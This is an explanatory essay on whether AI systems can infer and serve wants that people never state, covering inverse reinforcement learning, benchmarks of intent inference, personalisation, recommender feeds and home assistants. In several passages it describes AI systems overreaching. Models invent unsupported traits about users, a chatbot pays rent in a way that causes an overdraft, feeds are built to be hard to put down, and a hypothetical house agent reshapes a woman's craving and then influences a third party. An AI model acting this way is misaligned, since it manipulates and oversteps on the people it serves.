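The theorem rules out inferring wants from behaviour without assumptions. One approach is to assume that people have certain known biases and build these into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe methods developed by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman that infer a person's preferences together with her biases, including a tendency to plan only a short way ahead. A system that doesn't account for such biases may treat someone's repeated lapses as strong evidence of what she likes.

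Many psychologists think people discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to rewards that are very close. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1 point, exercising −16 and the benefits 30. She counts the current step in full, divides the value of the next by 2 and divides the one after that by 3. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, she values exercising and its benefits at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

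The woman might behave like this too, asking the agent at noon to lock the old messages and at ten that night to unlock them. A noisily rational model with fixed rewards and ordinary discounting would not easily explain both requests. A hyperbolic model could, because comfort and sleep are both hours away at noon, but by ten the comfort is immediate and so counts for more.

This is progress, but Skalse and Abate prove that even with the right model of such a person, her behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for her. "Best" is also ambiguous, because she prefers one plan at ten and a different one at noon.

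Researchers can also model limited attention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) deals with people for whom gathering information takes effort. It uses their behaviour in several environments to estimate a range of possibilities for what they value and for how much effort attention takes them.

Overall, Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who don't optimise well.

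### How accurate the model must be

Some errors in the assumed planner are harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if a system gets only β wrong, the rewards it infers are too large or too small but still rank a person's options correctly. But even a slight error about her discount factor, or about what her actions lead to, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one.

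These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. In experiments cited by Skalse and Abate, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of human behaviour could cause large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who demonstrate a task. A wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward, but if the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the aim, the reward keeps a bias that no number of demonstrations can remove.

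A model can fit a person's behaviour well and still be wrong. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen can be explained as noisily rational, but the reward in that explanation may not be the person's own. The woman's log meets this condition, since she sometimes reads the messages and sometimes doesn't.

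A person's past choices also may not show whether she would want an agent to rearrange her home. Suppose the messages comfort the woman half the time and upset her the other half. Her choice to open them depends only on the average, so a reward of 4 for feeling comforted and 0 for feeling upset fits her behaviour as well as 0 for comforted and 4 for upset. If the agent then hid the upsetting messages, the change would be a great improvement under the first reward function and a loss under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models can't guarantee a correct answer once the effects of a person's actions change, even slightly.

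Observing someone in different environments can help show what she wants. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the observer knows how she turns rewards into choices, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

### Learning the biases from examples

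In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of listing biases by hand. In one version, they trained a system on examples where they knew the reward, then used the planner it learned to infer unknown rewards. In another, they started with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to systematic mistakes. They reported significant practical difficulties.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes skipping the planner. It trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, again using tasks with known rewards.

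Behaviour is easier to interpret when we know what the person wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study of where professional tennis players choose to serve. The researchers could safely assume that servers want to win, so they could treat poor choices as evidence of false beliefs about which serves work. This would have been much harder if some players had secretly wanted to lose.

The house agent could look for similar cases where the woman's aim is clear. If she has a ticket for the 7:40 train but keeps pressing the snooze button, the agent can infer that she gives too much weight to immediate comfort. It would then have a reason to doubt that her late-night reading of old messages reflects what she wants overall. But a weakness for staying in bed may not carry over to reading messages. Somebody also has to label each training example with the person's true aim. That is easy for the train,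 but nobody can label a desire that the person herself doesn't know about, so the training data would lack the examples most like her case.

### Choices made in doubt

Laidlaw and Russell argue in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) that some choices reveal much more than others about what a person wants. No official would quarantine a traveller who certainly doesn't have a dangerous disease, so letting that traveller go reveals nothing about how the official weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms but no test result, officials with different priorities will decide differently, so each decision reveals something about the official's priorities.

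Suppose quarantining a healthy traveller does harm c and releasing a sick one does harm 1 − c. If the chance of disease is q, the expected harm is (1 − q) × c from quarantine and q × (1 − c) from release, so quarantine is better when q exceeds c. An observer who sees decisions at many levels of risk can therefore estimate c by finding the level at which the decisions switch from release to quarantine. The estimate is more precise when more decisions fall near that level, and halving the error takes roughly twice as many decisions.

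The method can also work despite some kinds of poor decision-making. Laidlaw and Russell show that if a doctor ignores part of each patient's record but makes the best use of the rest, an observer can still recover the exact trade-off under certain conditions, sometimes without knowing what the doctor ignored.

Suppose the woman's phone buzzes during dinner, and the message might be from her former partner or an advertisement. If she gets up to look whenever the chance that it's from him is at least 10%, then c is 0.1, and missing his message would be nine times as bad for her as getting up for an advertisement. This is better evidence than the 27 nights, because on those nights she knew what she was opening.

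However, Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than a mistake. Here that means she would rather see his message than miss it. But she might get up just as often if she dreads hearing from him and can't help looking. The method can measure how strongly she is drawn to look, but only after assuming that she wants his message.

### What people agree on

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a rational choice. An agent with the same assumptions could reject the theory that the woman wants nothing, or that she hates everything she does.

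People agree only up to a point, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can even change how people describe their own values.

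The woman's friends would probably agree that she likes sleep and loves her sister. If they knew only about the 27 nights, they might well disagree about whether she misses her former partner. They would want to know whether she had tried to stop. If she had locked the messages every afternoon and unlocked them every night, many of them would conclude that she wanted to stop and couldn't. The log records no such attempt, and she may never have made one.

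## How well do current AI systems infer wants that were never stated?

Behaviour alone can't settle what someone wants, but researchers can still measure how often an AI system guesses right when they know the answer. One experiment compares the two kinds of evidence the house agent has, what a person says and what she does. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. People could look back at their own choices as they wrote, and their bonus could depend on what the agent chose. Each person then chose in 13 new pairs, and Ellis and Huang counted how many of these choices Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could predict from different information:

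| What the agent had to go on | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

With just two of a person's harder choices, the AI did as well as it did with the person's written instructions. The instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to describe their own preferences. The AI's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People wrote more about the "highest" prize, while the AI wrote more about "expected value".

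People differed widely, which the averages don't show. Choices were the better guide for 46% of people, instructions were better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People could not tell which group they were in. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is statistically no better than chance.

When the two kinds of evidence conflicted, Claude favored the written instructions in 67% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. Two house agents with the same logs and the same wish might therefore treat the woman differently if they ran on different companies' models.

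Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person chose next. By that measure, an agent could predict the woman's late-night reading well without knowing whether she wants to read or can't stop. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when her words and choices differ, for example because she gives too much weight to the present.

Researchers have often tested AI systems on context that people leave out, less often on aims that are hard to put into words, and very little on desires that a person would deny. The woman who asked for calmer evenings may have left all three unsaid. She assumed that her sister's calls would get through. She might struggle to explain what calm means to her, much as people struggled to describe their taste in lotteries. And if she wants her former partner back, she might deny it.

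### Context that people leave out

People often share something without saying what response they hope for. *They Infer What You Meant* tested models on messages such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier sentence showed either that the sender was proud of the birdhouse and wanted recognition, or that they wanted blunt criticism. The study trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two cases apart. The probe did so almost perfectly in six fairly small open models, even on wordings it had not seen, while a classifier that used only the words did no better than chance.

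The models often failed to use this information. When the sender wanted recognition, three of the six models held back from offering feedback only 57–65% of the time, while the other three did so 82–93% of the time. Strengthening the internal pattern linked to the sender's intent raised one model's rate from 65% to 98%.

The probe also did well when the sender only hinted at what they wanted. In some messages, the birdhouse was a birthday present for the sender's mother, which was meant to suggest a wish for recognition. In others, it was a portfolio piece, which was meant to suggest a wish for criticism. The probe was right 87–95% of the time. But the author decided what each hint implied, and someone giving their mother a birdhouse might be glad to hear about a loose nail before she gets it.

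An agent also has to look for context that isn't in the message. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. In one task, two colleagues want to listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent has to connect the earbuds and switch the sound to mono, or each person will hear only one channel. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Models often failed because they acted before checking context such as the calendar or the current settings.

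That score understates how well models would handle everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. They also didn't let the agents ask the user questions.

*PASK* (2026) tests a simpler judgement, whether a user needs help at all, based on a profile and a fragment of what the user said. When the user did need help, Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 83.3 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5 scored 38.9. Many models were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both.

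Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies such questions in a simulated town where characters' moods, plans and availability stay hidden unless an agent looks them up. Its system first estimates, from 0 to 1, the gap between the literal question and what the user needs, then allows more look-ups when the gap is larger. On 100 questions, it scored 0.804 out of 1 for covering the hidden need. An agent with the same tools but without the gap estimate scored 0.733, and one that answered only the literal question scored 0.223.

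Coverage rose by 0.29 when the user needed to know whether someone was available, but fell by 0.09 for questions about "latent goals". In one of these, the system used all its look-ups on a single character and missed the point of the question. The "latent goals" questions test whether an agent finds private facts about the town's characters, not whether it infers a user's hidden desires, so they are weak evidence of how well the system could infer what the woman wants.

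Eight human raters saw no clear overall advantage in the system's answers and rated them less accurate than the simpler agent's. Searching also helped less on questions with larger estimated gaps. A house agent that is sure the woman means more than she says shouldn't search through more of her messages for that reason alone.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether asking questions helps. In its example, a customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the customer's account and causes an overdraft. The experiment used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks. The researchers showed the model the human's intended plan but hid some of the human's goals, then asked it to name all the goals.

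None of the four models tested asked a question unprompted, though the prompts called for an immediate answer. When the researchers told models to ask questions first, Google's Gemma named exactly the right goals in 42% of the block puzzles, up from 13%, but Alibaba's Qwen fell from 52% to 37% on the rover puzzles. Across all the puzzles, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the human didn't have rose from 11% to 36%, so asking questions can evidently increase over-reading as well as reduce it.

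Another AI model, DeepSeek, played the human in these conversations. It had the full list of goals and sometimes recited it, and it sometimes gave false information. Someone who can list her goals on request is easy to help. The woman could probably list her goals for her sister's calls, but she couldn't list a desire she doesn't know she has.

### Aims that are hard to put into words

An agent that learns from choices has to work out what those choices have in common. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments. All of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants to make informed decisions, or only that the patient likes family doctors.

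In one test, a model saw up to 40 choices in which a user always preferred options that combined a particular value, such as avoiding harm, with a particular superficial feature, such as formal language. The model then had to predict which the user would choose when no option offered both. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 predicted the value only 30% of the time, and they did no better with 40 examples than with five. Telling the models to go by the value raised the figure only to 33%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%.

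If the lamp was dim and her sister called on every evening the woman chose to repeat, models like these would tend to keep the dim lamp and drop the call. Newer models may do better, but more logs of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because the dim lamp and the call would still appear together.

The choices fit the value and the feature equally well, so they don't make either prediction correct, and the 30% figure doesn't show that the models were usually wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable, and that values and features rarely coincide perfectly in real life. They also found that models could match options to values accurately once they were told which value was involved, so the hard part seems to be inferring the value from the choices.

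Sometimes a person doesn't yet have an aim that a system could infer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes someone who asks for a personal essay with a unique tone but can't say what tone. They realise that they want something revealing but restrained only after finding one draft too emotional and the next too distant. A clarifying question would have failed because the person had no answer to give.

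Kim and colleagues used simulated users to train models to offer options that help people find out what they want. Each simulated user had a tree of aims running from vague to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. The user can't ask for a cat until the model has offered one or asked about it, and the model gets a point for each aim it uncovers. In creative writing, the best trained model scored 45.2% for uncovering aims, compared with 39.0% for the same model with only written instructions to help users explore.

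The benefit for real people was less clear. In a study of 75 people, 84% of those using the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. With about 25 people in each group, that is a difference of roughly one person. However, participants finished sooner with the trained model, and some felt it had anticipated what they wanted.

The simulated user's tree contains the cat from the start, so the model can only discover aims that are already there. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may start with no direction and form their aims during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. In the human study, only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference. This could mean that people were discovering settled aims, but they might equally have stuck with ideas the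 model had given them.

### Assuming too much about a user

A system that remembers its users has more evidence about them and more chances to read too much into it. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented user, such as a job, a weekend of rock climbing and a cat that spilled some coffee. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the user or describing the user's apartment. A separate AI model judged whether the three facts supported each claim the models made about the user, and a human checker agreed with it on 95% of a sample.

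Depending on the model, 35–49% of claims went beyond what the facts supported. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer, 0.7–4.6% of claims failed the same check. Similarly, the house agent might report, when asked, that it can't tell why the woman rereads the messages, but still plan her Friday around a reunion.

The tasks themselves explain some of the unsupported claims. Describing a stranger's apartment from three facts requires inventing details, and 58% of the claims in that task lacked support, compared with 27% in the birthday gift task. The judge also counted a guess as unsupported even if it matched the user's full profile, so the study measured how often models went beyond their evidence, not how often they were wrong.

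Guesses can also build up in a system's memory. In a small pilot with two invented users, GPT-5.5's list of inferred attributes grew from about 19 to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. It still described one user as having an "urban professional lifestyle" after that user mentioned visiting a big city for the first time for fun. The models had instructions to keep earlier attributes, which inflated the totals. But if a house agent kept its guesses like this, "misses former partner" could stay in the woman's profile long after the evidence suggested otherwise.

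Memory can make answers worse even when everything in it is true. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without memory on 1,700 questions built around 20 users. It penalised them for bringing up irrelevant personal details, agreeing too readily and repeating themselves. Adding memory lowered scores by 26–61%, and the more elaborate memory systems tended to lower them more than simple retrieval did. The systems fetched memories even for questions unrelated to anything they had stored, and the models then gave those memories more than twice as much weight as the question. Filtering the memories helped a little, but often made useful personalisation worse.

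*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that mentioned that the user was a retired police officer when answering a question about GDP. Other answers were correct but ended with personal guidance nobody had requested, such as mental health resources. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) points out that an agent can remember a detail accurately but use it in the wrong setting, for example by mentioning a user's interest in cosmetic surgery when recommending a hotel. The house agent would make that mistake if it counted the 27 nights correctly but brought them up while the woman's sister was on speakerphone.

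### Desires that a person would deny

To score a system's guesses, researchers need something to count as the right answer, known as the ground truth. The main tests of inference used these:

| Study | What the person left unsaid | What counted as the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| *They Infer What You Meant* | Context | The intent its author wrote into each message |
| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | Context | A checklist that reviewers agreed on |
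| Li and colleagues | Context | A need the researchers wrote for each question |
| Sikes and Sreedharan | Context | The full list of goals in the puzzle |
| Ellis and Huang | An aim that is hard to put into words | What the person chose next |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | An aim that is hard to put into words | A value the researchers built into the choices |
| Kim and colleagues | An aim that is hard to put into words | The simulated user's tree of aims |

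None of these studies tests a desire that the person would deny. Researchers could give a simulated user such a desire, but the test would show only whether a system can find what they had put there. With a real person, they would need a way to establish that the desire exists.

Asking people what they want can't settle whether a system has correctly inferred an unconscious desire. If the system infers that a woman wants her former partner back and she says no, either she or the system could be wrong. People's own answers are a reasonable check on inferences about anxiety, because anxious people can usually report that they are anxious. In *Who We Are, Where We Are*, one model estimates anxiety from people's writing, and its scores correlate at .63 with a standard questionnaire.

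Researchers usually rely on expert judgement instead, and the implicit motive models described earlier were trained on experts' codes. According to *Social Media Unrest Prediction during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an annotator needs about 20 hours of training to code these motives. Even trained coders who agree with one another can be wrong about the person.

Another option is to test for consistency. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as understanding intent if it responds in the same way to different wordings of one intent and differently to different intents. The paper acknowledges that intent is hard to define precisely. A model could pass this test and still be wrong about what the woman wants. It might interpret every wording of "make my evenings calmer" as a wish for her former partner, and interpret her other requests differently.

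The user's sense of being understood is no better a check. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. Some people's models could draw on earlier conversations or a profile of the user, while others had neither. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalisation did. The woman might therefore come to feel that her agent knows her simply because she talks to it every day.

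Even if she came to accept its theory about her former partner, the choice blindness experiments give reason to doubt her agreement, and her behaviour can't show whether the theory is right either.

The cocaine experiment described earlier avoided these problems because the researchers knew which button delivered the drug. A similar test of an AI system would hide a known reward in one of two options and check whether the system could infer from people's behaviour that they were drawn to it. Success would show that the system can detect simple desires people are unaware of, but not that it can recognise a longing for a particular person, which researchers have no comparable way to plant or verify.

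## Can a system arrange a person's surroundings around unspoken wants?

A system can serve a want without naming it or proving that it exists. If someone lingers on videos of dogs, a video app can show them more dogs without a theory of why they linger. To do this, the app has to sense something about the person, use it to model what they want, change their surroundings to fit the model, and check whether the change was right.

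The house agent could follow the same four steps. It reads the woman's logs, infers that the old messages comfort her, puts them on the bedroom screen at ten, and then looks for signs that her evening went better. Companies already sell products that do some of the sensing, modelling and altering. Checking is harder because most of the signs a system can collect are more records of behaviour, which may not show whether the person got what they wanted.

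### A cursor that followed brain signals

*Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that completed all four steps on a very small scale. Each participant wore 64 electrodes on the scalp and watched a cursor jump between the points of a grid with a red target in one corner. Over 600 random jumps, a program learned to distinguish the person's brain response to a jump straight at the target from their response to a jump away from it.

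Sixteen people then watched the cursor again while the program classified their response to each jump. If the response looked favourable, the program made the cursor more likely to move in that direction again. The participants pressed keys to judge each jump, but the key presses had no effect on the cursor. Their brain activity did affect it, which they didn't realise. The table gives the typical number of jumps the cursor needed to reach the target:

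| Grid | Random movement | Steered by brain signals | Perfect feedback (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

The brain signals closed 82% of the gap between random movement and perfect feedback on the small grid and 88% on the large one, although the program had learned only from the small grid.

The participants were unaware of their influence, but they knew the goal. The researchers had shown them the target and told them to judge whether each jump helped to reach it. In the cocaine experiment described earlier, people were unaware of the motive itself. Zander and colleagues could also check the result easily, because they had chosen the target.

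Zander and colleagues suggested going further, with an electronic book that changes its story according to the reader's emotional reactions, perhaps without the reader knowing. A system could also choose actions to provoke reactions. The house agent, for example, might briefly dim a lamp to see how the woman responds. Zander and colleagues warned that such a system could pursue aims contrary to the user's, and that reading automatic responses endangers informed consent. They thought users should always be able to find out what the system is doing and why.

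Other brain interfaces do different jobs. According to *Visualization and workload with implicit fNIRS-based BCI*, many studies of systems that adapt to a person's brain state without deliberate commands estimate mental workload. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with a brain implant who deliberately moves a computer cursor by imagining movements, for about two hours a day.

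### A feed that reasons about intent

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, carry out the first three steps for huge numbers of people. Many do this by finding items that tend to appear together in people's histories. The RecGPT Team's *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that also reasons about why people act. The system runs on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform with hundreds of millions of daily users.

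A language model condenses a shopper's history into short notes. One note might describe a devoted fan of a K-pop group who collects its albums and merchandise, and another a parent who buys formula and clothes for a baby under six months old. The system updates the notes every two months, so the parent's note later changes to toddler toys and walkers. It combines the notes with recent clicks to infer what the shopper may want next. In one case it inferred that a user was a serious badminton player with an attacking style and recommended rackets, strings and other equipment.

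The report calls this "latent intent reasoning". "Latent" refers to how the system saves computing power, by compressing a chain of reasoning about 2,700 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) into 10 special tokens that engineers can turn back into readable text. The word doesn't mean that the shopper is unaware of the intent.

The main reward in training is a click score from Taobao's ranking model, averaged over the 100 highest-scoring products that the system's suggestions bring up. The suggestions must also meet minimum standards for quality, variety and length. With the reasoning and this training, the system's hit rate for the product categories people went on to click rose from 30.5% to 36.9%. In a live trial against the previous version, the share of displayed items that people clicked rose by 1% and the value of sales by about 4%.

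Human annotators also checked the notes and found that 83% of the patterns fitted the shopper's behaviour. This supports the system's inference that he played badminton, but neither the check nor the sales figures can show whether he was glad he bought another racket. He presumably already knew that he played badminton, so the inference either saved him a search or led him to buy something he wouldn't have searched for.

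### Homes and generated worlds

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has a feature called Hunches, which looks for patterns in how people use their lights and other devices. *Alexa Can Now Adjust Your Smart Home Devices* (2021) reports that Amazon announced Hunches in 2018 to suggest changes, and in January 2021 began letting users have Alexa make them without asking each time. According to Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*, users have to turn on these automatic actions and can choose which to allow, such as those for lights or plugs.

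If the woman leaves her bedside lamp on until midnight while she reads, a feature like this might learn to leave it on for her. It would follow a pattern in her evenings, whatever the reason for it, and make reading slightly easier.

Newer assistants can sense and remember more. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says that Alexa+, the current version of Amazon's assistant, can learn the patterns of a home and start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person. *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* (Bonnett, 2026) lists memory for personal details among the assistant's features. Google's equivalent can search days of video from home cameras, and Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that it can now start a routine when a camera detects something. 9to5Google describes a user asking it to make an empty house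 look occupied at night, which is a wish in the sense used here.

These products still have trouble with plain commands. Keverenge wrote in November that turning off the bedroom lights and setting timers had become "recurring headaches" for Google's users (*Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, 2026). Later that month, Google fixed bugs in follow-up commands and in stopping music or video (Keverenge, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, 2026). A home assistant of late 2026 can observe a great deal and change the lights, locks and sound, but its model of the household consists largely of routines, stated preferences and remembered facts, none of which requires a theory of what someone secretly wants.

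Software can alter a virtual world far more freely than a house. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person can move through in real time for a few minutes. The person can type further requests to change the weather or add characters. These changes don't depend on which objects are physically in the room, but the person still has to say what they want. If developers connected such a generator to a sensor like the one Zander and colleagues used, the scene could change with the person's reactions instead, much as the planet in *Solaris* responds to its visitors without being asked.

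### Two selves, one record

A company that sincerely wants to make its users happy may still be misled by their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because the guest evidently loves chips, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

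Their model divides a person into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it, and if the item appeals to it, the person goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it allows for what the impulsive self will do. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
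- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

If she opens the app, the averages are:

value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

items per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items she wants on reflection. The second covers the items she watches after she has had enough, and on each of these she loses W and gains nothing.

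Suppose the woman watches short videos in bed. Each is worth 2 points to her while she still wants to watch, and the same time asleep is worth 1. At first q is 0.8 and p is 0, so she watches five videos on average and gains five points. The company then tries some changes:

| Feed | q | p | Videos watched | Value to her reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
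| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these feeds keep her watching for eight videos, but one is worth 8 points to her and the other 2. A company that measures only the length of her visits can't tell which of the two it has built. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, her visits get longer until they are worth nothing to her. After one more small increase, she stops opening the app, and the company suddenly loses its most engaged user.

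Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that a pull is always bad, since the videos that hook her may also be better. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, her visits are worth the most, about 6.5 points, when p is about 0.55. But her visits are longest when p is about 0.9, and those are again worth nothing.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is open to dispute. It also assumes that opening the app is always a considered decision, so the woman's 27 nights of reading would be 27 decisions that the messages were worth her time. Robinson and Berridge's research suggests otherwise, because a cue such as the sight of the phone can trigger wanting before she has considered anything.

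### Asking people about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a real feed gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, based on predictions of what they would reply to, share or linger on. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets randomly and, for each tweet, asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

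People rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher overall than the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets. The algorithm's picks also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

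Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Milli and colleagues infer that the algorithm serves people's revealed preferences better than their stated ones, especially on politics. Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices at least as well as the plain list, which is evidence against the view that such feeds mostly show people things they would rather avoid.

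The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan material than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed at about the same level. So a feed based on what people say they want might show them more of what they already believe.

The third feed had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. It didn't record which tweets each person lingered on in daily use, so it can't show that anyone lingered on tweets they said they didn't want.

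### What these systems serve

The cursor served a goal that its users knew about. Hunches follows patterns in how people use their devices, and Taobao's system looks for those that predict clicks and purchases, many of which reflect interests the shopper would happily confirm. Feeds that maximise engagement also pick up impulses, but people often know those impulses well. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people must know their impulses, because otherwise the reflective self could not work out that the app is no longer worth opening.

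Nobody designed these systems to find desires that their users would deny, but a system that responds only to behaviour could serve such a desire without anyone realising it. If the cocaine users had pressed buttons on a screen, and software had enlarged whichever button they pressed more, it would have enlarged the cocaine button. Neither the users nor a programmer who saw only the counts would have known why.

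A system can therefore already arrange a person's surroundings around an unconscious desire, at least a simple one that shows up in repeated choices. But no current system can reliably recognise that it has done so. Suppose the house agent puts the old messages on the bedroom screen, and the woman now opens them on 30 nights out of 30. If the agent measures success by how often she opens them, it has succeeded. But longing, habit or compulsion could each produce the same increase, and the new arrangement may itself have strengthened the urge.

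A better check would need a different kind of evidence, such as her rating of each evening the next morning. The Twitter audit suggests that ratings can give a system information that engagement doesn't. Her ratings would at least show whether she thought the evening had been calm, which is what she asked for, but not whether she wants her former partner back.

### Surroundings that other people share

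A digital feed is easy to fit to one person. Two people can open Taobao in the same room and see different products, and the company can try a new version on 1% of its traffic and withdraw it if it fails. But most things in a house are the same for everyone who lives there. If the woman has a flatmate, an agent that dims the living room at nine dims it for both of them. The agent may also have learned the wrong person's habits, since a record of when the lights went off may not show who turned them off.

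Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that once someone switches a home to the new assistant, everyone there can use it. Others in the home may also be watched. Google's *Gemini for Home* suggests that users ask their cameras, "What time did the kids get home?" The answer is convenient for the parent, but the children may not want anyone to have it.

Digital surroundings also affect other people, though less visibly. Milli and colleagues point out that an algorithm that rewards some kinds of tweet encourages people to write more of them, which then appear even in the feeds of people who don't use the algorithm. The companies that run such systems also have their own interests. Taobao's system serves merchants as well as shoppers, and Google tells businesses that they can use its home technology to build "monetizable, proactive services". An assistant's unrequested suggestions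 may suit the seller better than the user.

Social surroundings are the hardest to arrange, because they consist of people who make their own decisions. The house agent can book a table at the restaurant where the woman's former partner eats on Fridays, but it can't make him pleased to see her. To make a welcome more likely, it would have to find out his plans or try to influence him, and he never asked it for anything. A generated world could avoid his refusal by giving her a character who looks and talks like him. That might be enough if she only misses his company, but not if she wants him to want her back, because that depends on what he decides.

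## Do the rearranged surroundings change the wants themselves?

If putting the old messages on the bedroom screen strengthens the woman's urge to read them, the agent's action leads to a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving them. Such shifts are a problem for any system that learns from behaviour, because it ends up measuring a want it helped create.

### A guess that comes true

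Suppose she had been rereading the messages mainly to find a date for a dispute over money. Her craving for them was weak, at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent knows nothing about the dispute, guesses from the 27 nights that the craving is about 0.7, and starts putting the messages on the screen at ten. Suppose also that each of these feedings closes a tenth of the gap between the craving and 1. The first night takes it from 0.2 to 0.28 and the second to 0.352. After n nights,

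craving = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9^n

After ten nights that comes to about 0.72. If the agent measures the craving now, the result will almost exactly match its guess, even though the guess was badly wrong when the agent made it.

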